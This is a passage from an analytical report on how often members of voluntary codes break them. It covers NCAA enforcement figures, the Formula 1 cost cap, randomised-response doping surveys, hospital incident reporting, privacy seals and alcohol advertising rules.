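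In Kaplow and Shavell's model, by contrast, stronger detection always makes reporting more attractive. The results differ because Kaplow and Shavell's inspectors examine people who have reported nothing, while Lyon and Maxwell's activist looks only at firms that have published something. If an association audits its members' reports but never visits members who file none, a cautious member has a reason to stop reporting.

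### Where the two sides make different predictions

King and Lenox state the dispute as two incompatible hypotheses. Members of a scheme without penalties should improve faster than similar companies outside it if informal control works, and more slowly if members exploit the scheme. The other rows of the table apply the same reasoning to self-reports and penalties.

| What to observe | If formal penalties are necessary | If informal control is enough |
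|---|---|---|
| Members' progress compared with that of similar non-members | Slower, or no faster | Faster |
| Self-reports after outside checks weaken | They fall sharply | They continue where members value candour |
| Conduct after the scheme adds inspections and expulsion | It improves markedly | It changes little |

Some findings are consistent with both sides of the argument. Poor performers may join a scheme to hide or because they have the most to learn, so a high share of polluters among members does not show which side is right. A small gap between members and non-members does not prove that the scheme has failed, because it may have spread good practice through the whole industry or turned public pressure on the companies outside it. King and Lenox therefore also tested whether the industry as a whole improved faster once Responsible Care began, although a faster trend could have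 other causes.

Testing any of these predictions requires a measure of members' conduct that does not depend on what they choose to tell their association. King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that American factories must report by law, which gave them figures from before and after the programme began. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

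## What sports bodies' own records show

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, has unusually long records of how its members enforce their own rules. No law requires universities to join. The members write the rules, which cover matters such as recruiting, athletes' grades and hours of practice, and they must report their own breaches. People from other member schools make up most of the committee that decides serious cases. The association's database of those cases goes back to 1953, and its annual reports count what its staff receive, investigate and punish. Together, these sources provide figures for most of the stages between a tip-off and a penalty.

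### From a lead to a penalty

The NCAA grades breaches by how much harm or advantage they involve. In Division I, the top tier of competition, a Level I violation seriously undermines the integrity of college sport or brings a substantial advantage, according to the NCAA's *Understand how the infractions process works*. A Level II violation brings a more than minimal but less than substantial advantage. A Level III violation is isolated or limited and brings at most a minimal advantage. Divisions II and III have two grades, major and secondary. Below, "serious" means Level I, Level II and major violations, and "minor" means Level III and secondary violations.

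A serious case begins with a lead, which may be a self-report, a phone call, a social media post or something that enforcement staff hear from their contacts. The staff open a case if the lead is credible and specific enough, but many leads are too vague or describe conduct that no rule forbids. The staff have two ways to handle a credible lead that doesn't merit a full investigation, and the public hears of neither. According to *Enforcement Self-Study* (Duncan, 2019), a report by the NCAA's head of enforcement to its president, they can pass the lead to the school for information, or they can ask the school to investigate itself and report back, then close the matter if they accept its findings.

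If an investigation finds enough evidence, the staff submit allegations to the division's Committee on Infractions. The NCAA's *Divisions I, II and III 2024-25 Infractions Annual Report* (2026) says that investigations take eight months on average and that preparing the charges takes another four. The Division I committee has up to 24 volunteers, including university presidents, athletics directors, conference officials, former coaches and some members of the public with legal training. A panel of three, five or seven members hears each case, and members with a conflict of interest do not take part.

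Lenox worried about this arrangement in the chemical industry, where executives judged companies like their own. The NCAA's panels, however, rarely have to choose between two accounts of what happened. Of the 30 Division I decisions in 2024-25, 25 were negotiated resolutions, in which the staff, the school and the people involved had agreed on the facts, violations and penalties before the panel saw the case. The panels took five days on average to decide these and rejected one. Only one of the 30 decisions was fully contested.

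Earlier figures also suggest that the staff's decisions matter more than the committees'. Between 2016 and 2019 the committees upheld 93% of the violations that the staff alleged. Duncan takes this as evidence that the charges were well supported and says that the committees don't rubber-stamp them. But the rate would also be this high if the staff charged only what they were sure they could prove. Over those three years the staff received about 700 reports of potential serious violations a year and submitted 80 cases in total, about one for every 26 reports. Most reports never led to a charge, and nobody has counted how many of those were true.

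Schools and coaches whose cases reach a decision can face penalties that last for years. Probation averaged 3.2 years in the six Level I decisions of 2024-25 and 1.4 years in the 24 Level II decisions. Panels can also suspend head coaches, cut scholarships, cancel past results, or issue a show-cause order, which restricts what a coach may do at any member school that hires him. None of the 30 decisions barred a team from postseason play. The panels classed 18 of the 30 cases as mitigated and four as aggravated. They may have been lenient towards their peers, or they may have been rewarding candour as the rules intend. In January 2023 the NCAA revised the factors that determine penalties to give schools more reason to report themselves and cooperate, as it announced in its Division I report for 2021-22.

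### Six minor cases per school

The process for minor breaches is much shorter. The school reports the violation, the enforcement staff set a penalty, and the committee can review it. The staff processed 3,284 minor cases in calendar 2025, according to the NCAA's *Inside the Infractions Process* for that year. Of these, 2,233 were in Division I, 810 in Division II and 241 in Division III. *Are the Punishments Consistent?* (Walker, Soebbing and Seifried, 2021) uses 4,589 observations of Division I universities over 13 years, one per university per year, which implies about 353 schools. With that many schools, Division I averaged 6.3 minor cases per school in 2025. Ten more or fewer schools would change the average by only about 0.2.

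Typical cases include a coach who "bumps" into a recruit away from campus, too many phone calls, or an athlete who competes before the association has certified him. Penalties followed in 95% of minor cases, and in 99% of those involving recruiting, but they were light: a coach might lose the right to contact a particular recruit for a few weeks. Fines across the three divisions totalled $414,500, an average of about $126 per case, though many cases carry no fine. Coaches and other team staff received 95 suspensions, 56 of which went to head coaches, so fewer than 3% of cases led to a suspension.

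Duncan reports that virtually all of the 15,000 minor cases between 2016 and 2019 were self-reports, compared with about 35% of serious allegations. Members reported 30% of potential serious violations themselves in 2024, according to the NCAA's *Inside the Infractions Process* for that year, and 20% in 2025. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the later figures because it is a share of formal charges, not of potential violations. But in all three figures, most serious matters came from someone other than the offending school.

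Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict a gap of this kind. A school that reports a stray phone call faces little penalty and no bad press, because the NCAA doesn't publish individual minor cases. Reporting is also a condition of membership, and a school that hides minor violations may look worse if a major one comes out. But a school that reports payments to recruits can expect years of probation and a public decision.

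Schools may account for nearly all recorded minor breaches because hardly anyone else is looking for them. An outsider can't tell that a coach has texted a recruit on the wrong day. If schools reported one such breach in ten and the staff discovered none of the rest, self-reports would still make up the whole record. The six cases per school therefore measure what compliance offices find and report. A school with fifteen may have a diligent office, just as the hospital units with the most recorded drug errors may have had the most candid nurses. Schools submitted about 5,000 minor self-reports a year in the late 2010s and now submit a third fewer, but that fall is weak evidence by itself that breaches have become less common.

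### Serious cases over a decade

Over a decade, a large share of the most prominent schools commit serious breaches, although annual counts make these breaches look rare. Inside Higher Ed searched the NCAA's database and found that 53 of the 120 universities in the top level of college football had committed major violations, in any sport, between 2001 and 2010. The number was 54 in the 1990s, and an earlier survey by the same reporter had found 57 of 106 for the 1980s. Later counts cover different groups of schools and shorter periods.

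| Schools | Period | Found or charged with serious violations |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level football schools | 1980s | 57 of 106 (54%) |
| Top-level football schools | 2001-2010 | 53 of 120 (44%) |
| All Division I schools | 2003-2015 | 148 cases in 4,589 school-years (3.2% a year) |
| The five richest conferences | 2016-2019 | About 25% of schools in three years |

Eleven of the 53 football schools had two cases each, which makes 64 cases in 1,200 school-years, or 5.3% a year. If cases occurred independently at that rate, 42% of schools would have at least one in a decade, close to the 44% that did. Confirmed cases thus cluster very little at the same schools. The underlying misconduct may have been less evenly spread, because a single case often covers years of it. One case at Texas Christian University involved improper benefits to 22 current and prospective athletes over seven years.

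Walker and colleagues counted confirmed cases at 3.2% of schools a year across the whole of Division I, which by the same formula would reach 28% of schools in a decade. Big football schools are evidently more likely to have a confirmed case than the division as a whole. Duncan's figure for 2016-2019 is higher still, at 5.3% a year, though at that rate only 15% of schools would have a case in three years. Three things could each have raised the count. The richest conferences have more to gain from cheating, and rivals and reporters watch them more closely. The enforcement staff were also unusually busy, having brought 15% of all the cases decided since 1953 in the previous five years.

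It is also unclear how bad a violation has to be to count as "major". In the list for 2001-2010, 457 forbidden phone contacts with recruits by former coaches at California State University, Fresno, count as one case. So does the more than $600,000 in cash and other benefits that a University of Michigan supporter with an illegal gambling business gave to at least four basketball players. Josephine Potuto, who once chaired the infractions committee, told Inside Higher Ed that many of the cases she heard were different in kind from the pay scandals of the 1980s. Gene Marsh, another former chair, thought there might be "fewer violations and more people out there catching fish".

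Some of the other figures fit his suggestion. Findings that a football school had lacked institutional control, one of the gravest charges, fell from 31 in the 1990s to 14 in the 2000s, while findings of failure to monitor, a milder charge, rose from six to 23. Bans from postseason play fell from 31 to six. But cases of academic fraud and other academic violations rose from eight to 15, which worried Marsh. He partly blamed rule changes that let weaker students play as freshmen and then penalised teams whose athletes did not progress towards a degree. The fall in severe penalties is weak evidence that conduct improved, because the committee may have become more lenient towards the same conduct.

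One federal case showed the limits of what the NCAA's staff can uncover. In 2017 federal prosecutors in New York charged ten people, including assistant coaches, over corrupt schemes in men's college basketball. They dropped the charges against one, and the others pleaded guilty or were convicted. Men's basketball was already near the top of the NCAA's own list of offending sports, but the NCAA lacked the FBI's wiretaps, subpoenas and undercover officers. Between February 2020 and November 2021 the NCAA's committee decided seven cases that stemmed from the indictments.

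Duncan acknowledges that it is "virtually impossible" to count violations that people conceal. His department could count the serious violations it knew about and those it charged, and by 2019 it had begun looking for a way to estimate the total, including violations it never heard of. The annual reports since then contain no figure for that total, the true breach rate. Anonymous surveys of college athletes are one way to estimate it without relying on schools to report themselves.

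### Leads fell by half while decisions doubled

In the most recent annual figures, leads about possible serious violations fell by half between 2023-24 and 2024-25, while the number of cases opened hardly changed and the number of Division I decisions nearly doubled.

| Academic year | Leads | Cases opened | Share of leads opened | Division I decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 (leads and cases in Division I only) | 565 | 118 | 21% | 14 |
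| 2023-24 | 724 | 86 | 12% | 16 |
| 2024-25 | 351 | 84 | 24% | 30 |

The table's first row comes from the Division I report, except for the number of decisions, which comes from the later NCAA report (the original gave 15). The second row comes from the NCAA's *Divisions I, II and III 2023-24 Infractions Annual Report* (2025). The number of leads in 2021-22 can't be compared directly with the numbers for later years, which cover all three divisions. The figures for cases opened are comparable enough to show a decline, because the later reports contain about a quarter fewer cases despite covering more schools and defining an opened case more loosely, as one that "may have" led to a formal investigation.

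The number of leads halved, but the number worth investigating barely fell, so most of the leads that disappeared were ones the staff would have set aside. If schools had behaved better, both numbers should have fallen. However, if the staff open about as many cases as they have investigators for, better behaviour would not reduce the number of cases opened until good leads ran short. A change in what the staff log as a lead would produce the same pattern, though the reports don't mention one.

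The doubling of decisions is also weak evidence that conduct got worse. A case spends about a year with the enforcement staff, so most decisions in 2024-25 came from leads of earlier years, when leads were plentiful. Many of the decisions also resulted from sports betting. Betting was the most common type of serious violation in calendar 2025, at 33%, up from 4% in 2024.

The rules on betting changed at the same time. Under new legislation, the staff can treat a school's responsibility for a betting violation as minor if the conduct did not compromise a contest and was not meant to, and the school had supervised its people properly. Every school with a betting case in 2024-25 met these conditions, so only individuals faced serious charges. This comes close to withdrawing the commitment, because although athletes and coaches still may not bet, conduct that could once have put a school on the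 list of serious offenders now counts as a minor violation, and the public can't see the school's name. A decade count like Inside Higher Ed's would therefore fall even if betting became more common.

The number of minor cases fell slightly, from 3,573 to 3,329. It should have risen if schools had started filing betting matters as minor cases. Schools may still have shifted a modest number, since the total is much larger than the number of leads and a bigger fall in other minor cases could have hidden the increase.

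Weaker detection is harder to dismiss as a reason for the fall in leads, because self-reports fell faster than other leads. Leads numbered 670 in calendar 2024 and 348 in 2025. If the self-reported shares of 30% and 20% apply to these totals, self-reports fell from about 200 to 70 (65%), while other leads fell from about 470 to 280 (41%). Self-reports fell even though the association had already increased the reward for them. Schools may have had fewer serious violations to report, the new betting rule may have meant that some no longer had to be reported as serious, or schools may have judged that it was safer not to report. The association's figures don't show which explanation is right, so the near-halving of leads doesn't establish that breaches halved too.

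### Formula 1 inspects every team

Formula 1 motor racing polices its cost cap quite differently. Since 2021 the cap has limited what each team may spend on designing, building and running its cars, so that the richest can't outspend the rest. The teams approved it unanimously. Each year they submit their accounts to the Cost Cap Administration, an office of the sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA). The office reviews every team's accounts, so it doesn't need a lead to start an inquiry. A complete review is feasible with only 11 teams, though the latest one still took almost eight months.

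Formula 1's spending cap for 2025 started from $135 million for 21 races, with more for extra races and inflation, according to Mint's *Williams broke Formula 1's spending limit by £627,000*. The cap excludes marketing and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid employees. An overspend of less than 5% is a minor breach, and a team that stays within the cap but makes errors in its paperwork commits a procedural breach. The administration can settle either kind with an Accepted Breach Agreement, in which the team accepts the finding and a penalty. A larger overspend must go to a panel of judges, and if they confirm it, the team must lose championship points.

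Unlike universities, teams don't judge each other, though they have some say in who the judges are. The FIA's General Assembly elects the panel's 12 judges from candidates proposed by its member associations, groups of at least five teams, or groups of at least three engine manufacturers (Primary Ignition, *Williams signs FIA accepted breach agreement on 23 November*, 2026). The judges had no part in the latest cases, because Aston Martin settled its case for 2024 and Williams and Alpine settled theirs for 2025.

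| Season | Overspends | Procedural breaches | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Red Bull, £1,864,000 (1.6%) | Aston Martin; Williams (late accounts) | Red Bull: $7 million and 10% less aerodynamic testing for a year. Aston Martin: $450,000. Williams: $25,000 |
| 2022 and 2023 | None | Alpine and Honda, as engine makers, for 2023 | Settlements |
| 2024 | None | Aston Martin (late audited accounts) | Settlement |
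| 2025 | Williams, £627,000 (0.48%) | Williams; Alpine | Williams: a fine and 1.5 percentage points off its testing allowance for a year. Alpine: a fine |

Before the FIA ruled on 2025 spending, only Red Bull had exceeded Formula 1's cost cap, according to Crash.net's *FIA announce outcome of cost cap review following breach rumours*. Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach*, published in November 2026, reported a second case. With ten teams a season from 2021 to 2024 and 11 in 2025, there were two overspends in 51 team-years, or about 4%. The rate of serious cases in college sport is similar, but the two are hard to compare because the FIA has checked the accounts of the teams it calls compliant, whereas investigators may never have visited a university with no serious case.

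Procedural breaches are mostly about bookkeeping. RACER's *FIA confirms nine teams in compliance with F1 cost cap* (2025) reports that Aston Martin committed one for 2024 by missing the 31 March deadline for audited accounts, although it had sent in unaudited ones on time. Alpine left some marketing and staff costs out of its figures for 2025 but would have been under the cap with them included. FIA (2024) describes similar breaches by Alpine and Honda, which had both stayed under the separate limit for engine makers. Counting procedural breaches as well as overspends would raise the number of teams' offences since 2021 from two to at least six.

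Even whether a team overspent, and by how much, depends on how one reads the accounting rules. Williams excluded the administrative costs of reorganising the company because it believed they fell outside the cap, and the FIA accepted that it had acted in good faith. Red Bull's excess for 2021 would have been 0.37% instead of 1.6% if tax had been treated differently, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Williams και Alpine παραβίασαν το cost cap*. A full review doesn't prevent such disputes, but it reveals them within a year, and one body then applies its reading to every team.

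It is less clear whether the penalties are large enough. Red Bull overspent by roughly $2.4 million and was fined nearly three times that amount. If the extra spending had been worth only what it cost, a 35% chance of being caught would have been enough to make it a bad bet. But a team that overspends wants a faster car, which may be worth far more. Lewis Hamilton, who drove for a rival team, complained that there had been no real punishment and predicted that others would take the same risk. His prediction has not come true in the published results, which show only one team exceeding the cap since, by a smaller margin and apparently by mistake. The fines for 2025 are secret, but *Williams, Alpine fall foul of F1's 2025 cost cap* (Cleeren, 2026) puts the usual range for a breach like Alpine's at $300,000 to $500,000.

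A review of accounts can also miss spending that teams have arranged to keep outside the budget cap. Coop (2026), in *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*, reports that the FIA has added an article to its regulations for the coming season to stop teams from having people work on the Formula 1 car while officially belonging to another department. Until the article takes effect, a team that does this may defeat the purpose of the cap without being counted as breaching it.

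## Surveys and outside checks that find unreported breaches

A governing body can count only the breaches it learns of. Researchers can estimate the rest by surveying people who might have broken a rule, or by checking the conduct independently of that body. If there is an official count of the same conduct, dividing the estimate by that count shows roughly how much the official record misses.

Surveys are easy to run, but people hide misconduct even when they answer anonymously. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), a review of doping surveys, describes a German study that randomly assigned athletes to either a direct question or a method that disguises each person's answer. Only 0.2% admitted doping when asked directly, fewer than the 0.81% of German athletes who failed official tests. The disguised method put the figure at 6.8%, about eight times the official rate.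 Both methods put illegal drug use at about 7%, so the athletes seem to have been hiding doping in particular.

### How randomised response works

Warner devised the disguised method, called randomised response, in 1965. In his version, the respondent throws a die that nobody else sees, and the result determines whether the question is "Have you ever used illicit drugs?" or "Have you never used illicit drugs?" The interviewer hears a yes or a no without knowing which question it answers. Because both questions are about drugs, some respondents may suspect a trick. A 1969 version therefore replaces one of them with a harmless question to which researchers already know how many people will say yes.

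*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) used the 1969 version on tablet computers. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday he or she knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether he or she had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. Only the athlete knew whose birthday it was, and so which question he or she had answered.

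The first ten days of each month make up about 33% of the year, so about 67% of athletes should answer the doping question. At one event 1,203 athletes took part, and the published result corresponds to roughly these numbers:

1. About 396 athletes answer the birthday question, and half of them (198) say yes.
2. The other 807 answer the doping question.
3. About 550 athletes say yes in all. Subtracting the 198 leaves 352 who said yes to doping.
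4. Dividing 352 by 807 gives a doping rate of 43.6%.

If λ is the share of all athletes who say yes and p is the chance of getting the doping question, the general formula is

doping rate = (λ − (1−p) × ½) / p

Disguising the answers makes the estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4% to 47.9%, about one and a half times as wide as it would be if the same number of athletes had honestly answered a direct question. Ulrich and colleagues also did not ask about age, sex or country, in case athletes feared being identified, so they had less information for checking whether the sample was representative.

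A "yes" is evidence that an athlete doped, though not proof. If 43.6% of the group had doped, about 80% of those who said yes had doped. An athlete who realises this has a reason to say no whether or not they doped. Some designs avoid the problem by removing the word "yes" from the answer. In a survey of 2,269 male gym users, analysed in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, "yes" and "no" switched rapidly between a circle and a square until the respondent pressed a button. He then answered "circle" or "square". The "yes" stopped in the circle five times out of six, so researchers could work out the group's rate.

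### Doping at two events in 2011

Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and at the Pan-Arab Games, a multi-sport competition, in Qatar. About 93% of the athletes they approached at each event took part. Officials tested 440 athletes at the World Championships, and 2 were positive (0.5%), while 24 of the 670 tested at the Pan-Arab Games were positive (3.6%). The table shows each estimate of doping in the past year divided by the share of positive tests. The "counting method" is a second questionnaire that athletes answered at the same events.

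| Estimate | World Championships | Ratio to positive tests | Pan-Arab Games | Ratio to positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday method, all respondents | 43.6% | 96 | 57.1% | 16 |
| Birthday method, without the fastest respondents | At least 30% | 66 | At least 45% | 13 |
| Counting method, 2022 analysis | 21.2% | 47 | 10.6% | 3 |
| Counting method, 2023 analysis | At least 36.7% | 81 | At least 39.9% | 11 |

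These ratios compare doping over a whole year with the results of tests that detect most substances only for a short time, so an athlete who stopped doping months earlier could count as a doper in the survey and still pass the test. The ratios for the World Championships also depend on only two positive tests, and a third would have lowered one of them from 96 to 64.

Athletes had to tap "yes" twice to reach the questions, and some apparently kept tapping it. To allow for these careless answers, Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% of respondents, which lowered the estimates to 30-31% and 45-49%. Removing more people made little further difference. They treat 30% and 45% as minimums, because dopers who lied or refused to take part would have pulled the estimates down.

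Petróczi worked on the 2018 study, but in 2022 she and different colleagues argued that its estimates might be much too high. They analysed the counting method, which showed athletes four statements about birthdays and one about doping and asked only how many were true. Athletes pressed the same button for zero and five, so no answer could reveal that someone had doped. This method gave estimates of 21.2% and 10.6%. Blood records suggested that 18% of endurance athletes at the same World Championships had used blood doping, but those records would not show other kinds of doping.

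The counting method has a built-in test of whether people follow the instructions. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so 6.25% of athletes (one in 16) should press "0 or 5", whether or not they have doped. At the World Championships, 12.8% pressed it. The best-fitting model implied that 32% of athletes had ignored the instructions, and Petróczi and colleagues think these athletes probably ignored them on the birthday questionnaire too.

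They suggest that athletes uneasy about the doping question could have switched to the harmless one by thinking of another birthday, which would have moved the birthday method's estimate up towards 50%. But about 78% of those due to answer the doping question would have had to switch to turn a true rate of 21.2% into 43.6%, and no amount of switching could produce 57.1%. Many birthdays may also have been guesses. Where births go unregistered, official forms often give 1 January, a date that leads to the harmless question and a "yes". For that to explain the whole gap, about 22% of athletes at the World Championships and 41% at the Pan-Arab Games would have had to think of someone with that birthday.

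The results of a British study are harder to explain. Petróczi and colleagues used both methods on club athletes and estimated past-year doping at 55.4% with the birthday method and 12.8% with the counting method. The higher figure would mean that doping was more common in British clubs than at the World Championships, which is difficult to believe.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the counting method had failed a simpler check. Athletes at the Pan-Arab Games had answered a question about vitamins and other supplements. The birthday method found that 70% had used them in the past year, close to the 69% of men and 71% of women in a review of other studies, but the counting method found only 8.6%. In Petróczi and colleagues' own review of 653 athletes' doping control forms, about 37% listed supplements taken in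 just the previous few days.

According to the reply, the 2022 analysis gave low estimates because athletes had to keep a running total in their heads, and anyone who forgot a true statement would report too low a number. If 55% of athletes had doped and everyone counted only three-quarters of the true statements, the 2022 analysis would give an estimate of 11.2%. A model that allows for forgetting gives the higher figures in the last row of the table. It fits the Pan-Arab answers better than the 2022 model but the World Championships answers worse, so the answers alone aren't enough to tell which model is right.

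The two sides' estimates for the World Championships are closer than their headline figures suggest. The counting method's 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7% to 32.7%, which includes the birthday method's minimum of 30%. Even the lowest estimate, 21.2%, is 47 times the share of positive tests. The intervals for the Pan-Arab Games are far apart, but the low estimate comes from the questionnaire that missed most supplement use.

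Nearly six years passed between the survey and its publication. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which paid for the survey, first had to negotiate with the athletics federation over who had the right to publish the results, and the federation then negotiated with the researchers. Ulrich and colleagues state that neither organisation restricted their analysis. But researchers who need a federation's permission to survey its athletes are not fully independent of it.

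*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used randomised response or similar methods, so its results depend less on any one event. Among competitive athletes in samples drawn from several sports, an estimated 14.1% had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 21.1%). Authorities confirm violations by 0.6-0.7% of tested athletes a year, so the estimated rate is 20 to 24 times the confirmed rate, or 13 to 35 times allowing for the confidence interval. This comparison is fairer than one based on a single event because both figures cover a year, but the two groups of athletes still differ, since many of the surveys included regional or student competitors. Fewer than half of the studies measured how many respondents ignored the instructions, and the average among those that did was 29%.

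### What college athletes admit

The NCAA's records on American college sport can be compared with a survey of players published in 2012. Researchers used questionnaires to ask a random national sample of 2,000 men in Division I football and basketball programmes about their own conduct. 60% said they had broken no rules while schools were recruiting them, but 70% said they had broken at least one since starting college. Most of these infractions were minor and made college life a little more comfortable. Fewer than 2% admitted a serious one, such as taking a gift or cash worth more than $100.

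A football squad of 85 and a basketball squad of 15 would include about 70 players who had broken a rule. At the recent average of about six minor cases a year, a school records about 25 cases in four years across all its sports. The two men's teams alone would therefore have nearly three rule-breakers for every case the school records. The ratio is rough, because one case can involve several players and one player can break many rules.

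Even if few players commit serious infractions, many schools can have at least one player who does. The formula for a developer with many releases also applies to a squad with many players. If each player has a 2% chance of committing a serious infraction, the chance of at least one in a football squad of 85 is 1 − 0.98^85, or 82%. For a basketball squad of 15, it is 26%. Since fewer than 2% of players admitted a serious infraction, the football figure may be too high. It falls to 57% if each player has a 1% chance, and to 35% if each has a 0.5% chance.

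These figures assume that players break the rules independently of one another. That is doubtful, because players in the survey who associated with rule-breaking teammates were more likely to break the rules too. If 8% of players offended at a quarter of schools and nobody did at the rest, the average would still be 2%, but only 25% of schools would have an offender.

In the 2000s the NCAA confirmed serious cases at 5.3% of top-level football schools a year, a rate that would reach about 20% of them in four years. If 82% of squads had an offender in that time, there would be about four squads with an offender for every school with a confirmed case. With the clustering in the example, the ratio would be close to one. The comparison is rough because the NCAA's serious cases cover every sport, and the committee might not class a $150 gift as serious.

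The true share of serious offenders could also be higher than 2%, because the questionnaire asked players directly. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* notes that, in surveys generally, athletes may stay silent for fear of stigma or a ban. No player admitted an academic violation, although the NCAA had confirmed academic cases at top-level football schools in both the 1990s and the 2000s. Players also couldn't report payments they didn't know about, such as money a coach had passed to someone else's family.

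### Checks that do not depend on a confession

A US government inspectorate found that 13.5% of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, had suffered an adverse event during their stay, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The inspectors then checked whether staff had reported these events in the hospitals' own reporting systems. All 189 hospitals in the review had such a system, and the patients had left hospital in October 2008, according to Fierce Healthcare.

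*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, estimated that the reporting systems had captured 14% of harm events, or about one in seven. Hospital administrators told the inspectors that staff had not regarded 61% of all the events as reportable, so fear of blame can't explain most of the gap. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. If staff had reported all of those, the systems would have captured 39% of harm events, or about one in 2.6, and capturing the rest would have required staff to change their idea of what to report.

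The inspectors measured harm rather than breaches. A patient can react badly to a drug even when everyone followed the rules, and a nurse can skip a required check without hurting anyone. The 14% is also an average, so it does not give any one hospital's reporting rate.

Privacy seals are closer to a voluntary commitment. TRUSTe, a certification company, let websites display its seal if they met its standards for handling personal information. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's robots checked downloads for spyware and entered a different email address into each site's forms to see which addresses received spam. This is a workable version of Swire's middle-initial trick, because a company has no other record it could use to correct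 the address.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified ones as untrustworthy. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, and a significant difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

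TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still end up with a worse group than average if less trustworthy sites are more likely to apply (adverse selection).

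The 5.4% can't be used to calculate a ratio of true to recorded breaches, because TRUSTe treated any site with a current seal as meeting its standards, which leaves no official count of breaches among certified sites. SiteAdvisor also looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's standards were about informed choice. A site that sends customers huge amounts of email after they agree to receive it might therefore fail SiteAdvisor's test but meet TRUSTe's standards. Edelman's comparison, like any made at a single date, also can't separate adverse selection from moral hazard.

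Researchers can check public alcohol advertising against the industry's own rules. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a systematic review, describes five studies that did so for websites and social media. In one, Noel and Babor found that 82% of a small sample of alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline, for instance by promoting irresponsible drinking.

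Advertisers could follow most of the code and still have a breach rate of 82%. If a code had 15 guidelines and each advertisement had an independent 11% chance of breaking each one, 83% of advertisements would break at least one. Raters also have to judge whether a picture of a party promotes irresponsible drinking, and an industry panel might judge it differently.

Breaches of an audience limit can be checked against viewing figures, which leaves less room for opinion. The American alcohol industry adopted a code in 2003 that says advertisements should not run where more than 30% of the audience is under age. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* examined national programmes popular with young people in 25 large television markets in 2010. For almost a quarter of the alcohol advertisements, the under-age share of the local audience was above the limit. Removing those advertisements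 without replacing them would have cut young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on these programmes by a third. The study covered only programmes popular with young people, so the rate across all television was probably lower. Advertisers could also have relied on national figures, and a programme's under-age share might be below 30% nationally but above it in one city.

*Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements over Japanese free-to-air television* found no alcohol advertisements during the hours when the industry had agreed not to show them, but almost 30% of advertisements for alcohol-flavoured soft drinks ran in those hours. Under the industry's code, advertisers should treat these drinks as alcoholic, but the code sets no hours for advertising them, so whether these advertisements were breaches depends on which part of the code one applies.

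An official record of upheld complaints does not show what share of advertisements break a code. *Australian alcohol policy 2001–2013 and implications for public health* explains that Australia's alcohol industry funds and runs its own advertising code, and experts interviewed for *What should be done about policy on alcohol pricing and promotions?* pointed out that enforcement begins only when a member of the public complains. The number of upheld complaints therefore depends on how many people know the code exists and bother to write. Noel and Babor instead measured the share of advertisements in their sample that were in breach.

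### Why no single multiplier works

The fraction of real breaches that gets recorded varies, so an association can't reliably estimate the real number by multiplying its count by a fixed number. The two sporting events of 2011 show how large the error can be. Multiplying the 3.6% of positive tests at the Pan-Arab Games by the World Championships' ratio of 96 implies that 344% of the athletes had doped. Multiplying the World Championships' 0.5% by the Pan-Arab ratio of 16 gives about 7%, a third of even the lowest survey estimate.

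The ratio of actual to recorded breaches is one divided by the chance that a breach is detected and confirmed, so it depends on who is looking and how hard. It is about three for securities fraud at large companies and about seven for harm in hospitals. An association that doubled its inspections could halve its ratio within a year, and anyone still using last year's ratio would then estimate twice as many breaches as there were.

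The ratio also depends on the unit researchers count, even if the detection rate stays the same. Suppose each school has 85 players, each player has a 2% chance of breaking a serious rule, and the association finds 14% of such breaches. Among players, the ratio is about seven. Among schools, 82% have at least one offender and 21% have one on record, so the ratio is only about four, because a school with several offenders appears in the record if any one of them is caught.

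Multiplying the number of breaches an association found by a fixed factor, such as seven, cannot correct a count of zero. The result is still zero, whether the members committed no breaches or nobody looked for them.

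## How often companies fail industry codes and public pledges

Researchers can also start from a list of promises and try to find out what happened to each one. A complete list gives them the total they need to calculate a failure rate, and it shows how many promises have outcomes that nobody can establish.

### Medicines marketing in the UK and Sweden

In many European countries the drug industry polices its own advertising. The British and Swedish trade associations each have a code that requires companies' claims to be accurate and balanced, forbids companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public, and limits the gifts and hospitality they may offer doctors. Each association appoints one body to judge complaints and another to hear appeals. Industry representatives hold six of the 12 seats on the Swedish appeal committee. The codes are voluntary, but national regulators have delegated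 much of the enforcement of advertising law to these bodies, so companies have more reason to comply than they would with a promise not backed by law.

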